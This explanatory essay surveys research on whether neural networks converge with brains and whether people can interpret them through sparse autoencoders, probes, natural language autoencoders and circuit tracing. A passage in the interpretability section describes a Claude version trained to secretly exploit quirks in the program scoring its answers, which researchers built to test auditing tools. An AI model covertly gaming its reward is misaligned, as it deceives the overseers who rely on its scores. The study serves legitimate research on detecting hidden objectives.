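If each network departs in its own way from one common solution, networks should most resemble other kinds of system on the stimuli where they agree with one another. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) tested this with four vision networks in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*. The researchers rotated the networks' responses to line them up as well as possible, then measured how far apart the responses to each picture still were. For the pictures on which the vision networks agreed most, their similarity to language models was up to twice as high as for random pictures. In 2024, Hosseini and other colleagues had found that networks were also better at predicting people's brain responses to sentences and images on which the networks agreed.

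These results suggest that the representations networks share with each other are also the ones they share with brains. A less interesting explanation is that networks form similar representations of pictures that show one obvious object, which would be easy for any system. Hosseini and colleagues do not settle which features of the pictures are responsible for the similarity.

The platonic hypothesis also implies that better language models should resemble brains more closely, and López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that they broadly do. In one study they review, each tenfold increase in a model's size improved its predictions of brain activity by about the same amount. In another, fine-tuning models to follow instructions improved the match by 6% on average. But when a third study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of the larger models shrank or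 even reversed. A fourth found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Together, these results seem to support a weaker conclusion, that language models have something in common with the brain but making them bigger may add little to the resemblance.

In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) examined how similar human brains are to one another, using fMRI recordings from eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. They built a separate map of each person's responses, using only photographs that none of the others had seen. They looked for a rotation that would turn one person's map into another's, without using any information about which points matched. They tested the rotations on 515 other photographs that everybody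 had seen, ranking these by how well they matched a given response in another person's brain. The correct photograph had an average rank of 2.7, compared with 258 for guessing, and ranked first 78% of the time.

A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the maps must have had much the same overall shape. Vision and language networks often don't match that closely. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also used a network's representations as a common map for all eight brains. The correct photograph then ranked 5.5th on average with the best of three vision networks and 7.9th with a language model. So even a text-only model captured a good deal of what the eight brains had in common in their responses to photographs. The photographs all showed everyday scenes, though, and people's representations of unfamiliar things may be less alike.

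In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) compared 14 networks, from five families, trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They used recordings of six people watching three hours of the television series *The Big Bang Theory*. Networks from which standard features of brain activity were easier to read also had representations more similar to those of networks from other families, both in which items were neighbours and in the overall arrangement.

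Waehner and colleagues then compared the EEG networks with vision and language networks that had processed the same scenes. Better EEG networks resembled language models more in how they arranged the scenes overall, but not consistently in which scenes they placed close together. This is the opposite of what Gröger and colleagues found for pictures and captions. The study used only six people and one television series, so the result needs repeating. But it shows that the Aristotelian revision, which fits pictures and captions well, may not hold for every kind of data.

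### Where networks and people part ways

All these comparisons used ordinary pictures, sentences and scenes. Researchers have also designed stimuli to reveal differences, and they have found large ones.

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues started with a photograph that a network correctly labelled as a panda. They changed every pixel by an amount too small for people to notice, and the network then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Such pictures are called *adversarial examples*. Many of them fool several networks, so the networks must have something in common that people lack.

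In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes like these to photographs so that a network would mislabel them, for example taking a dog for a cat. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary photographs fairly well. It must have learned from faint patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, although people can't see them. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the third premise, because the network and the people relied on different regularities in the same data.

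In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues started with noise and adjusted it until a late layer of a network responded just as it did to a natural picture or sound. People often could not recognise the result. Other networks often couldn't either, which suggests that each network is insensitive to its own particular set of differences between stimuli. These insensitivities are hard to detect with natural stimuli, because natural pictures that differ so much rarely produce the same response.

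Networks and people also differ on less exotic images. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a standard image network did so 22% of the time. Training the network on pictures whose textures were unreliable clues to the object made the gap much smaller, and some very large networks have since come close to the human preference for shape without such training. This difference seems to depend on how networks are trained.

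Getting better at a task doesn't reliably make a network more like a brain either. Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported in 2014 that networks that were better at recognising objects also better predicted the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object vision in monkeys. In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues found that as more recent networks became more accurate on a standard set of photographs, they became worse at predicting those responses and relied increasingly on parts of the picture that the neurons did not respond to. The contravariance principle can explain this if labelling photographs has stopped being a good substitute for what monkeys use their vision for. But the principle then makes firm predictions only when researchers already know what task the brain performs.

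Jeffrey Bowers, who had earlier criticised Bayesian models, and his colleagues argued more generally in 2023 that a good brain score doesn't show that a network works like the brain, because features of natural pictures tend to occur together. Things shaped like cats usually have fur, so a network that responds to fur can predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the shape of a cat. The prediction would fail for a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Bowers and his colleagues wanted researchers to run controlled experiments that vary one feature at a time, and pointed out that networks fail to reproduce many well-known findings about human vision.

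Tal Golan and colleagues replied that no single network represents the whole approach. Researchers can treat each network as a hypothesis, reject it when it fails and build a better one. This is a fair defence of networks as a tool for neuroscience, but it does less to support the third premise, which requires networks to resemble brains without anyone selecting the ones that do.

### Nature or human records of it

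Even where networks and brains form similar representations, the reason may be that people produced the text and photographs in the training data. People usually take photographs from head height, for example, and of things they think are worth photographing. A reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out that a network trained to predict English captions has to learn the concepts of English speakers, whether or not those concepts are natural.

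Bangachev and colleagues found that networks agree more about common words than about rare ones, and that their disagreement behaves like ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A word that appears 100 times as often should then have a tenth of the error. On this account, networks agree best about the things people write about most, which are not necessarily the most common or important things in nature.

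The concepts a system forms also depend on its sensors. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems with the same goals that differ only in that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera. Only the first will form a concept of blue. A defender of natural abstractions can reply that blue is still a natural concept and that the second system lacked the data for it. That seems reasonable, but it implies that a machine with sensors unlike human ones could form natural concepts that no person has.

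The best evidence that nature itself can produce convergence comes from the early stages of vision. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding program developed edge detectors without labels or captions, as did the brains of cats and monkeys. Many image networks develop them too. But Huh and colleagues note that the early layers of different image networks are more interchangeable than the later ones. One would look for concepts such as "cat" in the later layers, so similar edge detectors are poor evidence of similar concepts.

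Some philosophers and AI researchers accept that the representations are similar but reject the platonic explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks trained on different kinds of data share structure, but calls the platonic explanation unmotivated. Huh and colleagues propose that the networks are converging towards the probabilities of events in the world. Those probabilities are not a representation, so it is unclear what it would mean for representations to converge on them.

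Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a different problem, which goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity appears whenever a network processes a picture of a dog, or of a horse in poor light. The pattern could stand for dogs, with the horse as a mistake, or it could stand for anything that looks like a dog. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't settle this, because the pattern may be just as ambiguous there. Landau and Keren think researchers need to look inside the network to find out how the rest of it uses the pattern.

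A cleaner test would use data that people had little part in selecting. Astronomers have begun to try this with images and spectra of galaxies, and *The Platonic Universe* (2026) reports that larger networks generally form more similar representations of them. But many of those networks had first been trained on ordinary photographs, so human choices may still have influenced the result.

For a network that writes essays or labels photographs, it may not matter whether its resemblance to people comes from nature or from human records, since either would give it something in common with its users. The source of the resemblance matters much more for networks that learn from particle collisions or protein sequences. These are among the cases where scientists would most like an explanation, and the data contain few traces of how people see the world. Studies of photographs, captions and television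 programmes can't establish that such networks will converge with human brains.

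## What people can recognise inside trained networks

The argument's fourth premise is that a person who shares structure with a network can come to understand it. Researchers have mostly tested whether people can recognise what one part of a network responds to, which is easier. Understanding a network also requires knowing how its parts work together to produce an answer, and far fewer experiments test that.

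### Features from compression alone

In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) built a network based on efficient coding, a theory of the brain that neuroscientists mostly use to explain the eye and the first stages of vision. Each of the network's eleven layers only compressed the previous layer's output. The researchers then asked people to interpret the network.

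Inside the network, an image is a set of *channels*, each mapping how strongly one feature is present at each point. Every layer first applies nine fixed filters to every channel, eight for edges at different orientations and one for coarse brightness. The layer then mixes the results into a smaller number of new channels. Only this mixing is learned. A colour photograph starts with three channels, which the first layer turns into 27. The second layer expands these to 243 and mixes them into 64, and the third expands the 64 to 576 and mixes them into 64 again.

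The mixtures come from *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sums that vary most from one photograph to the next. Applied to the two neighbouring photoreceptors described earlier, it would keep the sum of their signals, which has 95% of the variance, and drop the difference. A retina in bright light should do almost the opposite. Passi and colleagues justify their choice with the same argument about noisy samples that was used to explain the texture experiments.

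A program worked out the mixtures for each layer in turn, starting with the first, from 10,000 photographs. It used no labels and never corrected an earlier layer because of an error in a later one. The early layers still came to respond to edges and colours, and the later ones to textures, shapes and objects.

To test whether people could recognise these features, the researchers passed a million photographs through the network. For each channel they tested in the last layer, they took the 48 photographs that produced the most activity and the 48 that produced the least, and split each set into two groups of 24. Participants saw one group as a target and chose which of two other groups matched it. One came from the same set as the target and the other from the opposite set, so guessing would be right half the time.

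Separate groups of 33 to 38 people did this for four networks with the same design:

| Network | Correct matches | Recognised, allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Compression in every layer, 10,000 photographs | 87% | 74% |
| Untrained | 68% | 36% |
| Compression in the last layer only | 60% | 20% |
| Trained on a million labelled photographs | 96% | 92% |

The last column assumes that people either recognised the match or guessed. If they recognised a fraction *r* of the matches, they would be right *r* + (1 − *r*)/2 of the time.

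The score of 87% is good evidence that a network tuned to natural images can develop features that people recognise, without being told what people care about. But the untrained network scored 18 points above guessing, nearly half of the trained network's 37. Its filters already detect edges, and almost any smooth way of ranking a million photographs will put similar ones at the extremes, such as dark close-ups at one end and bright skies at the other. So a recognisable feature is weak evidence that a network has learned anything. Researchers need to compare it with an untrained network, and many studies don't.

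The third network shows that compression alone is not enough. Its last layer compressed the output of ten random layers, and people did worse with it than with the untrained network. The useful features seem to depend on each layer building on the one before.

The comparison with the labelled network is harder to interpret, because that network had both labels and a hundred times as many photographs. Participants also saw only the 50 highest-variance channels of the 256 in the last layer. They responded more slowly to channels with lower variance (correlation 0.37), so they might have found the remaining channels harder.

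Passi and colleagues also used their networks to predict fMRI responses from eight people who each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. In brain areas that deal with objects, the compressing network predicted responses much better than the untrained one. Adding training with labels further improved the later layers' predictions. When trained on only 1,000 photographs, a network that compressed first and learned labels afterwards did better than one that learned from labels alone. With 10,000 photographs, the two performed about equally well. Compression might therefore help to explain how brains learn from so little, though other methods can also produce brain-like features. Passi and colleagues accept that compression doesn't replace learning from labels.

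In this experiment, the network trained on natural images was both more like the brain and easier for people to recognise than the untrained one. The fourth premise predicts this result, at least for recognition.

### Bigger networks are not easier to read

If convergence made networks understandable, the largest and most capable ones should have the most recognisable parts. In a study first released in 2023, Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested this on nine vision networks. They showed people images that strongly activated a unit and images that hardly activated it, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected more than 100,000 answers about 767 units.

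Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to recognise. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, and some of the latest seemed to do worse. This is a problem for the fourth premise, since the representations of larger networks seem to resemble each other most. Either the resemblance is too loose to help people, or single units are the wrong parts to look at.

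Individual units can be misleading because a network can store more features than it has units. Suppose a network has to store three features in the activity of two units. It can give each feature a direction in the plane whose axes are the two units' activities, with 120 degrees between directions. When only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Ignoring the negative values leaves the right answer. If two features are active together, both at strength 1, each measures only 0.5, so the method works best when few features are active at once. This arrangement is called *superposition*. A researcher who studied the units one at a time would find that the first responds to all three features, and might wrongly conclude that it represents nothing in particular.

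### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to recover the separate directions. It is a small network that learns to reproduce a larger network's activity from a few active elements. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, trace the idea to Olshausen and Field's sparse coding program, which applied it to images rather than network activity.

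Let *h* be the activity in one layer. The autoencoder has many directions **d**ⱼ, usually far more than the layer has units, and calculates a strength *z*ⱼ for each, which is zero or positive. In the simplest version, training minimises

E = ‖*h* − Σⱼ *z*ⱼ**d**ⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ *z*ⱼ.

The two terms have the same roles as in Olshausen and Field's cost function. Their program had to search for the best activities for each patch. A sparse autoencoder learns to calculate the strengths in a single step, which makes it fast enough for language models.

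The best-known example comes from Claude, Anthropic's language model. In 2024, researchers at the company found a direction that became active when text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the model received a picture of it. When they raised activity along this direction to a very high level, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The direction evidently affected what the model wrote, and anyone could recognise its connection to the bridge.

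Šekrst and Geld stress that readability plays no part in the training. Directions that nobody could interpret would do equally well on the cost function. People, or other language models acting for them, label each direction afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most. They test a label by using it to predict when the direction will be active in new text. A label can pass this test if it describes something that only tends to accompany the real feature, but it may then fail on different data.

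Untrained networks are a problem for the labels too. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as features from trained models. Text itself is highly structured, and a direction that responds to one common word is easy to label whether or not the network does anything useful with it.

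### What the labelled features leave out

Researchers can measure what a sparse autoencoder misses by replacing a model's original activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Researchers at OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, which shows that the features failed to reproduce activity that mattered for prediction.

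Practical tests of sparse autoencoders have also been disappointing. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind tried to use their features to detect harmful requests, but simpler methods that read the network's activity directly did better. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether the features control behaviour. The experimenters copied the strengths of five features from one prompt to another to see whether GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would switch its choice of verb to suit the second prompt. With a standard autoencoder, it never switched in 512 test cases. Two modified versions raised the success rate to 7% and 9%. The information about the verb may have been in the reconstruction error, which the edits left in place, or spread over many more than five features.

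Correct features can also fail to reveal why a network behaves as it does. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used AI agents to investigate a version of Claude with a hidden flaw. Its makers had taught it that the program scoring its answers had various quirks, such as giving higher marks to recipes containing chocolate, and had trained it to exploit them secretly. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting this quirk with the others, and the agents that used the autoencoder were no more reliable at finding the cause.

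Despite these failures, the features have some use, since adjusting the bridge direction changes what a model writes. But a collection of recognisable features can leave out a large part of what the model does, and the labels don't show which part is missing.

### Finding what one looks for

Another reason for caution is that the way researchers search may explain why they recognise so much inside networks. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out that many methods start from a property that people can already name. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model represents grammatical number collects singular and plural sentences, then trains a program, called a *probe*, to distinguish them using the model's activity.

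Suppose a network uses 1,000 distinctions and people have words for 100 of them. Probes for those 100 could all succeed, and researchers would still know nothing about the other 900. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem at first because they learn without labels, but researchers usually judge them by how many features people can label afterwards. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that published findings are a biased sample of what networks represent.

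Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect distinctions that people can't describe. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible states, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of dividing those states into two groups, a number with 309 digits and far too many for any practical vocabulary to cover. However, the same calculation applies to any ten objects with two states, such as coins, and nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary and useless to a network. They accept that only experiments can show which distinctions a network uses, so the calculation adds little to the argument about sampling, which is convincing without it.

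The matching experiment by Passi and colleagues is less affected by this bias, because they chose channels by variance and not by whether anyone could name them. Participants also only had to match pictures, so they could succeed without having a word for the feature. But the test still favours features that show up clearly in a group of photographs. To estimate how much people are missing, researchers could randomly sample the features that affect a network's output, count the ones nobody can interpret, and publish the failures along with the successes.

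### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so any resemblance to human ideas cannot have come from copying people's moves. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for familiar chess concepts, such as king safety, in its network and found many of them.

In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for directions in the activity of AlphaZero's network that separated the move sequences its search favoured from those it evaluated but ranked lower. They kept the directions that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Finally, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each remaining direction, and kept the direction only if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions.

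In the final test, four leading grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, with gains ranging from a few percentage points to about 40.

This is probably the best evidence that people can learn something from a network that they didn't already know. It also comes close to meeting the definition of a human-intelligible explanation, because a correct answer meant predicting AlphaZero's choice in a new position. But only four people took part, each solved only a few dozen puzzles, and no control group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Some of the gain may have come from practice or from differences between the puzzles.

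The grandmasters also learned from examples, without a written definition of any concept. They may have acquired a feel for certain positions, much as the students in the pendulum experiment could catch a ball whose path they couldn't draw. The researchers had also removed every concept that another network couldn't learn from examples, so the study shows that experts can learn some new machine concepts, but it can't show what share. Chess is a human invention with exact rules, so success with it may not carry over to networks that learn from nature.

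### Putting activity into words

Researchers have also trained language models to describe network activity in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, which consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first receives the activity from one point in a text and describes it in a few short passages. The second tries to recreate the activity from those passages alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

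The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h* is the real activity, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activity. It is 0 for a system that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. For three versions of Claude, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached between 0.6 and 0.8. In other words, 20% to 40% of the variation was lost on the way through English.

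The descriptions can reveal things the model never writes. An early version of Claude sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In the investigation of the model with a hidden flaw, agents that could read such descriptions found the underlying cause more often than agents that couldn't.

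The claims in the descriptions are less reliable. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often right when they concerned the broad theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring points. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their themes and check important findings by other methods.

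The descriptions are in readable English partly because the researchers first trained both copies of the model on summaries that Claude had written, and used a penalty during training to keep the style from drifting too far. In some early runs without this preparation, the text degenerated into gibberish even as the reconstructions improved. So accurate reconstruction doesn't require human concepts, or even text that a person can read. In the finished system, though, the reconstructions seem to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

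Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction tests the wrong thing, because a sentence could be enough to identify a pattern of activity while describing its role wrongly. Similarly, a library's shelf mark is enough to fetch the right book but contains nothing about the plot. Experiments that edit the descriptions partly answer this objection. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activity. The model then finished the line with the new rhyme about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but it doesn't confirm every statement in it.

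Better reconstruction can even make the descriptions less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained these autoencoders on the activity of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. At first, the model was usually better at identifying an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activity than from the essay itself. As training continued, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written or the method behind an answer to a mathematical problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for reconstruction had displaced details useful to people.

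A second method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds a direction in a model's activity for each word in its vocabulary. Moving the activity in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce the word now or later. In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detected it partway through the processing. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

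This gives another, far lower estimate of how much of a network people can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind that summary, reports that a few such word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activity. The two estimates are compatible because a natural language autoencoder can use several hundred words in any combination, whereas the lens usually allowed at most 25 single words or parts of words, each with a fixed direction.

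Variance is also a poor guide to importance. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens could express, typically 6% or 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

After researchers removed the part that the lens could read, the model still wrote fluently and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but it lost almost all of its ability to reason in several steps. The readable part therefore seems to include much of what people would most like to know about. The rest handles skills such as grammar, which people use without being able to describe most of how they do it.

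### Recognising a feature and understanding a computation

People can recognise features inside a trained network without knowing what the network does with them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards for an explanation. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match what happens in the network's layers. An explanation that meets only the first standard may fail when the inputs change.

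Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether the new methods help with prediction. In one case, the names of a function's inputs misled Gemma, an open model made by Google, as it read a short program. The two inputs were called "max" and "min", and Gemma gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. It made the error only once in 30 attempts after the investigators renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

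They built a test from many such cases. An AI judge received a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and had to predict whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Some judges could also consult labelled features from a sparse autoencoder, descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, or a third tool that answers questions about a model's activity. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two models and for judges from three companies.

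The tools didn't help because their output hardly ever connected the relevant part of the prompt to the behaviour, although it nearly always mentioned both. For changes that altered the behaviour, the natural language descriptions stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases. The judges were AI systems and could not experiment on the models, so people with more freedom might do better. But a human-intelligible explanation is meant to help people predict what a system will do, and recognising the features didn't help the judges do that.

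Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions cover what the activity contains at one point but not the algorithms that produce it. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a version that would describe what happens between two layers, but it is still at an early stage.

Researchers have had more success by tracing connections and then testing them. In a study of Claude that Anthropic published in 2025, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. As Šekrst and Geld recount, the researchers traced the answer, Austin, through a feature for Texas. When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If their account had been wrong, the replacement probably wouldn't have produced that answer. But the researchers had found the features in a substitute network trained to imitate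 Claude, and tracing each prompt took a lot of work. They reported that the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The same study shows why a model's own explanation can't replace this work. When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. The method it actually used is unusual but easy to understand once someone has found it.

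People can also understand a computation whose features they don't recognise at first. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Its internal activity consisted of waves whose purpose wasn't obvious. They found that the network was treating each number as an angle, as a clock does with hours. Nine o'clock is a turn of 270 degrees, and five more hours add 150. The total of 420 degrees is one full turn plus 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The network used several such clocks running at different speeds and combined them to pick out the right answer. It failed when the researchers deleted the few waves their explanation relied on, but still worked when they deleted the others.

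Nanda and colleagues' explanation of the network is much fuller than a label on a feature, and it depends little on how well the brain is suited to natural images. They reached it using trigonometry and experiments on the network. But the network had a single layer and did only one task, and nobody has yet explained a large language model nearly as completely.

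## Whether machine knowledge must be explainable to humans

Researchers may have failed to explain large networks because their methods are still new, or because some of what the networks have learned is beyond human understanding. Experiments haven't settled this, so scientists and philosophers also argue about it from general premises. They often confuse explaining a result with explaining the system that found it.

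People can understand how a system works without being able to follow its reasoning in a particular case. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Programmers wrote it by hand, and *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an essay that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites it as a superhuman system whose principles people understand. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so nobody could follow all the calculation behind a single move. Conversely, a student can understand a proof without knowing how the mathematician's brain came up with it.

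### Passing understanding on to a person

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every experiment. Scientists would find it extremely useful but would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions. Krenn and colleagues define the missing understanding using a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, by which scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as many small moving particles can see that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside, without working out by how much.

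Krenn and colleagues say that a machine understands something if it can recognise the consequences of a theory without exact calculation and use them in a new context, or if it can transfer its understanding to a human expert. In their proposed test, a teacher explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart, the teacher understands the theory. They add that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it, and they believe this should always be possible, even for ideas far beyond what experts know now.

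That last claim doesn't follow from the two conditions. If teaching a person is enough to show understanding, a machine that can't teach may still understand. It could meet the first condition by using a theory skilfully in new contexts, even if no human could follow the theory. To exclude this case, Krenn and colleagues would need to assume that human experts can learn whatever a machine can understand. They don't argue for this assumption, which is close to David Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers. They could make it true by definition if they refused to call anything "understanding" until a person shares it. But then machines might have a great deal of useful knowledge that didn't count as understanding, and people would be no better off.

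Krenn's own research provides evidence on both sides. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes programs that design physics experiments. In 2017, physicists studying one of the designs discovered a new way to produce entangled photons, particles of light whose measured properties are linked more closely than classical physics allows. It usually took them weeks to understand such a design. Krenn and other colleagues later built a program called Theseus, which represents an experiment as a graph of points and lines and removes the unnecessary parts. Physicists can usually understand its solutions immediately, and in one case they extended a solution to more complicated quantum systems as soon as they saw why it worked.

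They had less success understanding designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny ripples in space from events such as the collision of black holes. Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a program to find more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than the best human ones. Physicists can confirm this by calculation, but after half a year of analysis, the researchers still couldn't say why the designs worked. Krenn and Champion expect more cases like this and are now unsure whether people will ever fully understand a superhuman intelligence's solutions. This is a much more guarded position than the one Krenn and his colleagues took in 2022.

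Looking inside the program would not have helped much, because its method was already understood. It worked mainly by numerical optimisation, repeatedly adjusting the parts of a simulated detector to improve its sensitivity. Nobody could explain the resulting designs, but half a year is a short time in physics, so this failure is weak evidence of a permanent limit on human understanding.

A machine's solution can be better than anything people have designed without containing new ideas, though Krenn and Champion assume that it must contain them. A detector with a hundred adjustable parts could outperform a human design only because the program had set each part slightly better. In that case, physicists would already have the whole explanation and would be looking for a larger idea that didn't exist.

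As a remedy, they propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain discoveries with diagrams, exercises and answers to questions. They point out that people learn from one another by talking, not by inspecting each other's neurons. This seems promising for explaining results, because a student can check the lesson. If the teacher attributes a detector's sensitivity to the position of one mirror, a physicist can move the mirror in a simulation and see whether the sensitivity changes. The approach is much less reliable for explaining how the AI itself works. When Claude described how it had added two numbers, it gave the method taught in schools, not the one it had used.

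### Schwartz's scale of minds

Schwartz replied to Krenn and colleagues in the same journal issue as their article. He argues that human cognition is one point on a very long scale, and that minds far apart on it can't share their knowledge, just as people can't teach calculus to a cat. He says machines are moving along the scale about a million times faster than animals evolved, so people should expect machines to surpass them. Schwartz compares Krenn's position to a saying often attributed to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, that nobody understands an idea unless they can explain it to a child. Schwartz replies that a child and a Nobel laureate have the same cognitive capacity on the scale of evolution, so the fact that one can teach the other is little evidence of whether a machine could teach either of them.

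Schwartz measured scale by counting connections. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, a cat's 10 trillion and a honeybee's 1 billion. PaLM, a language model that Google released in 2022, had 540 billion parameters, or weights. A few years earlier, the largest similar models had about 100 million. Schwartz estimated that the number was growing tenfold a year, and expected language models to reach the human figure within a few years and pass it by the end of the decade.

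At that rate, a leading model in 2026 would have 5,400 trillion parameters, 54 times as many as a human brain has synapses. Training PaLM took about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The total rises in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model 10,000 times as large would need about 10²⁸ operations even if it trained on no more text than PaLM. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had needed fewer than 10²⁶. Designs that use only part of the network at a time can save a lot of computation, but probably not enough to make the forecast correct.

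Schwartz was much closer to the truth about what machines would achieve. In 2022 he asked how long it would be before they wrote original papers that put human scientists to shame, and four years later an AI system found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But if ability rose this fast without the expected growth in size, the number of parameters is a poor measure of how far apart two minds are. It was already a poor measure in 2022. Schwartz's count would rank PaLM below a cat, because it had about a twentieth as many connections as a cat's brain, yet a version of it called Minerva could answer college science questions and show its working.

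His argument from particle physics doesn't depend on the scale. A top quark is a heavy particle that decays almost instantly, often into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. Physicists traditionally identify such jets by looking for signs that theory predicts, such as traces of a W boson, one of the particles a top quark decays into. A network trained on simulated collisions does significantly better without being given the theory. Researchers can extract a few simple measurable quantities from what it has learned, but Schwartz says the network always does better than those quantities alone, and that the gap will grow.

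Researchers can sometimes explain what a network has learned. In 2021 Taylor Faucett, Jesse Thaler and Daniel Whiteson studied a network that recognised jets from W bosons better than six standard quantities combined. They took pairs of jets that the network and the six quantities ranked in different orders, then searched a large family of formulas for ones that agreed with the network. With the formulas they found added, the six quantities performed as well as the network, and one kind of formula had a physical meaning that earlier researchers had overlooked. However, recognising W bosons is easier than recognising top quarks, and their network was simpler than the best ones now in use.

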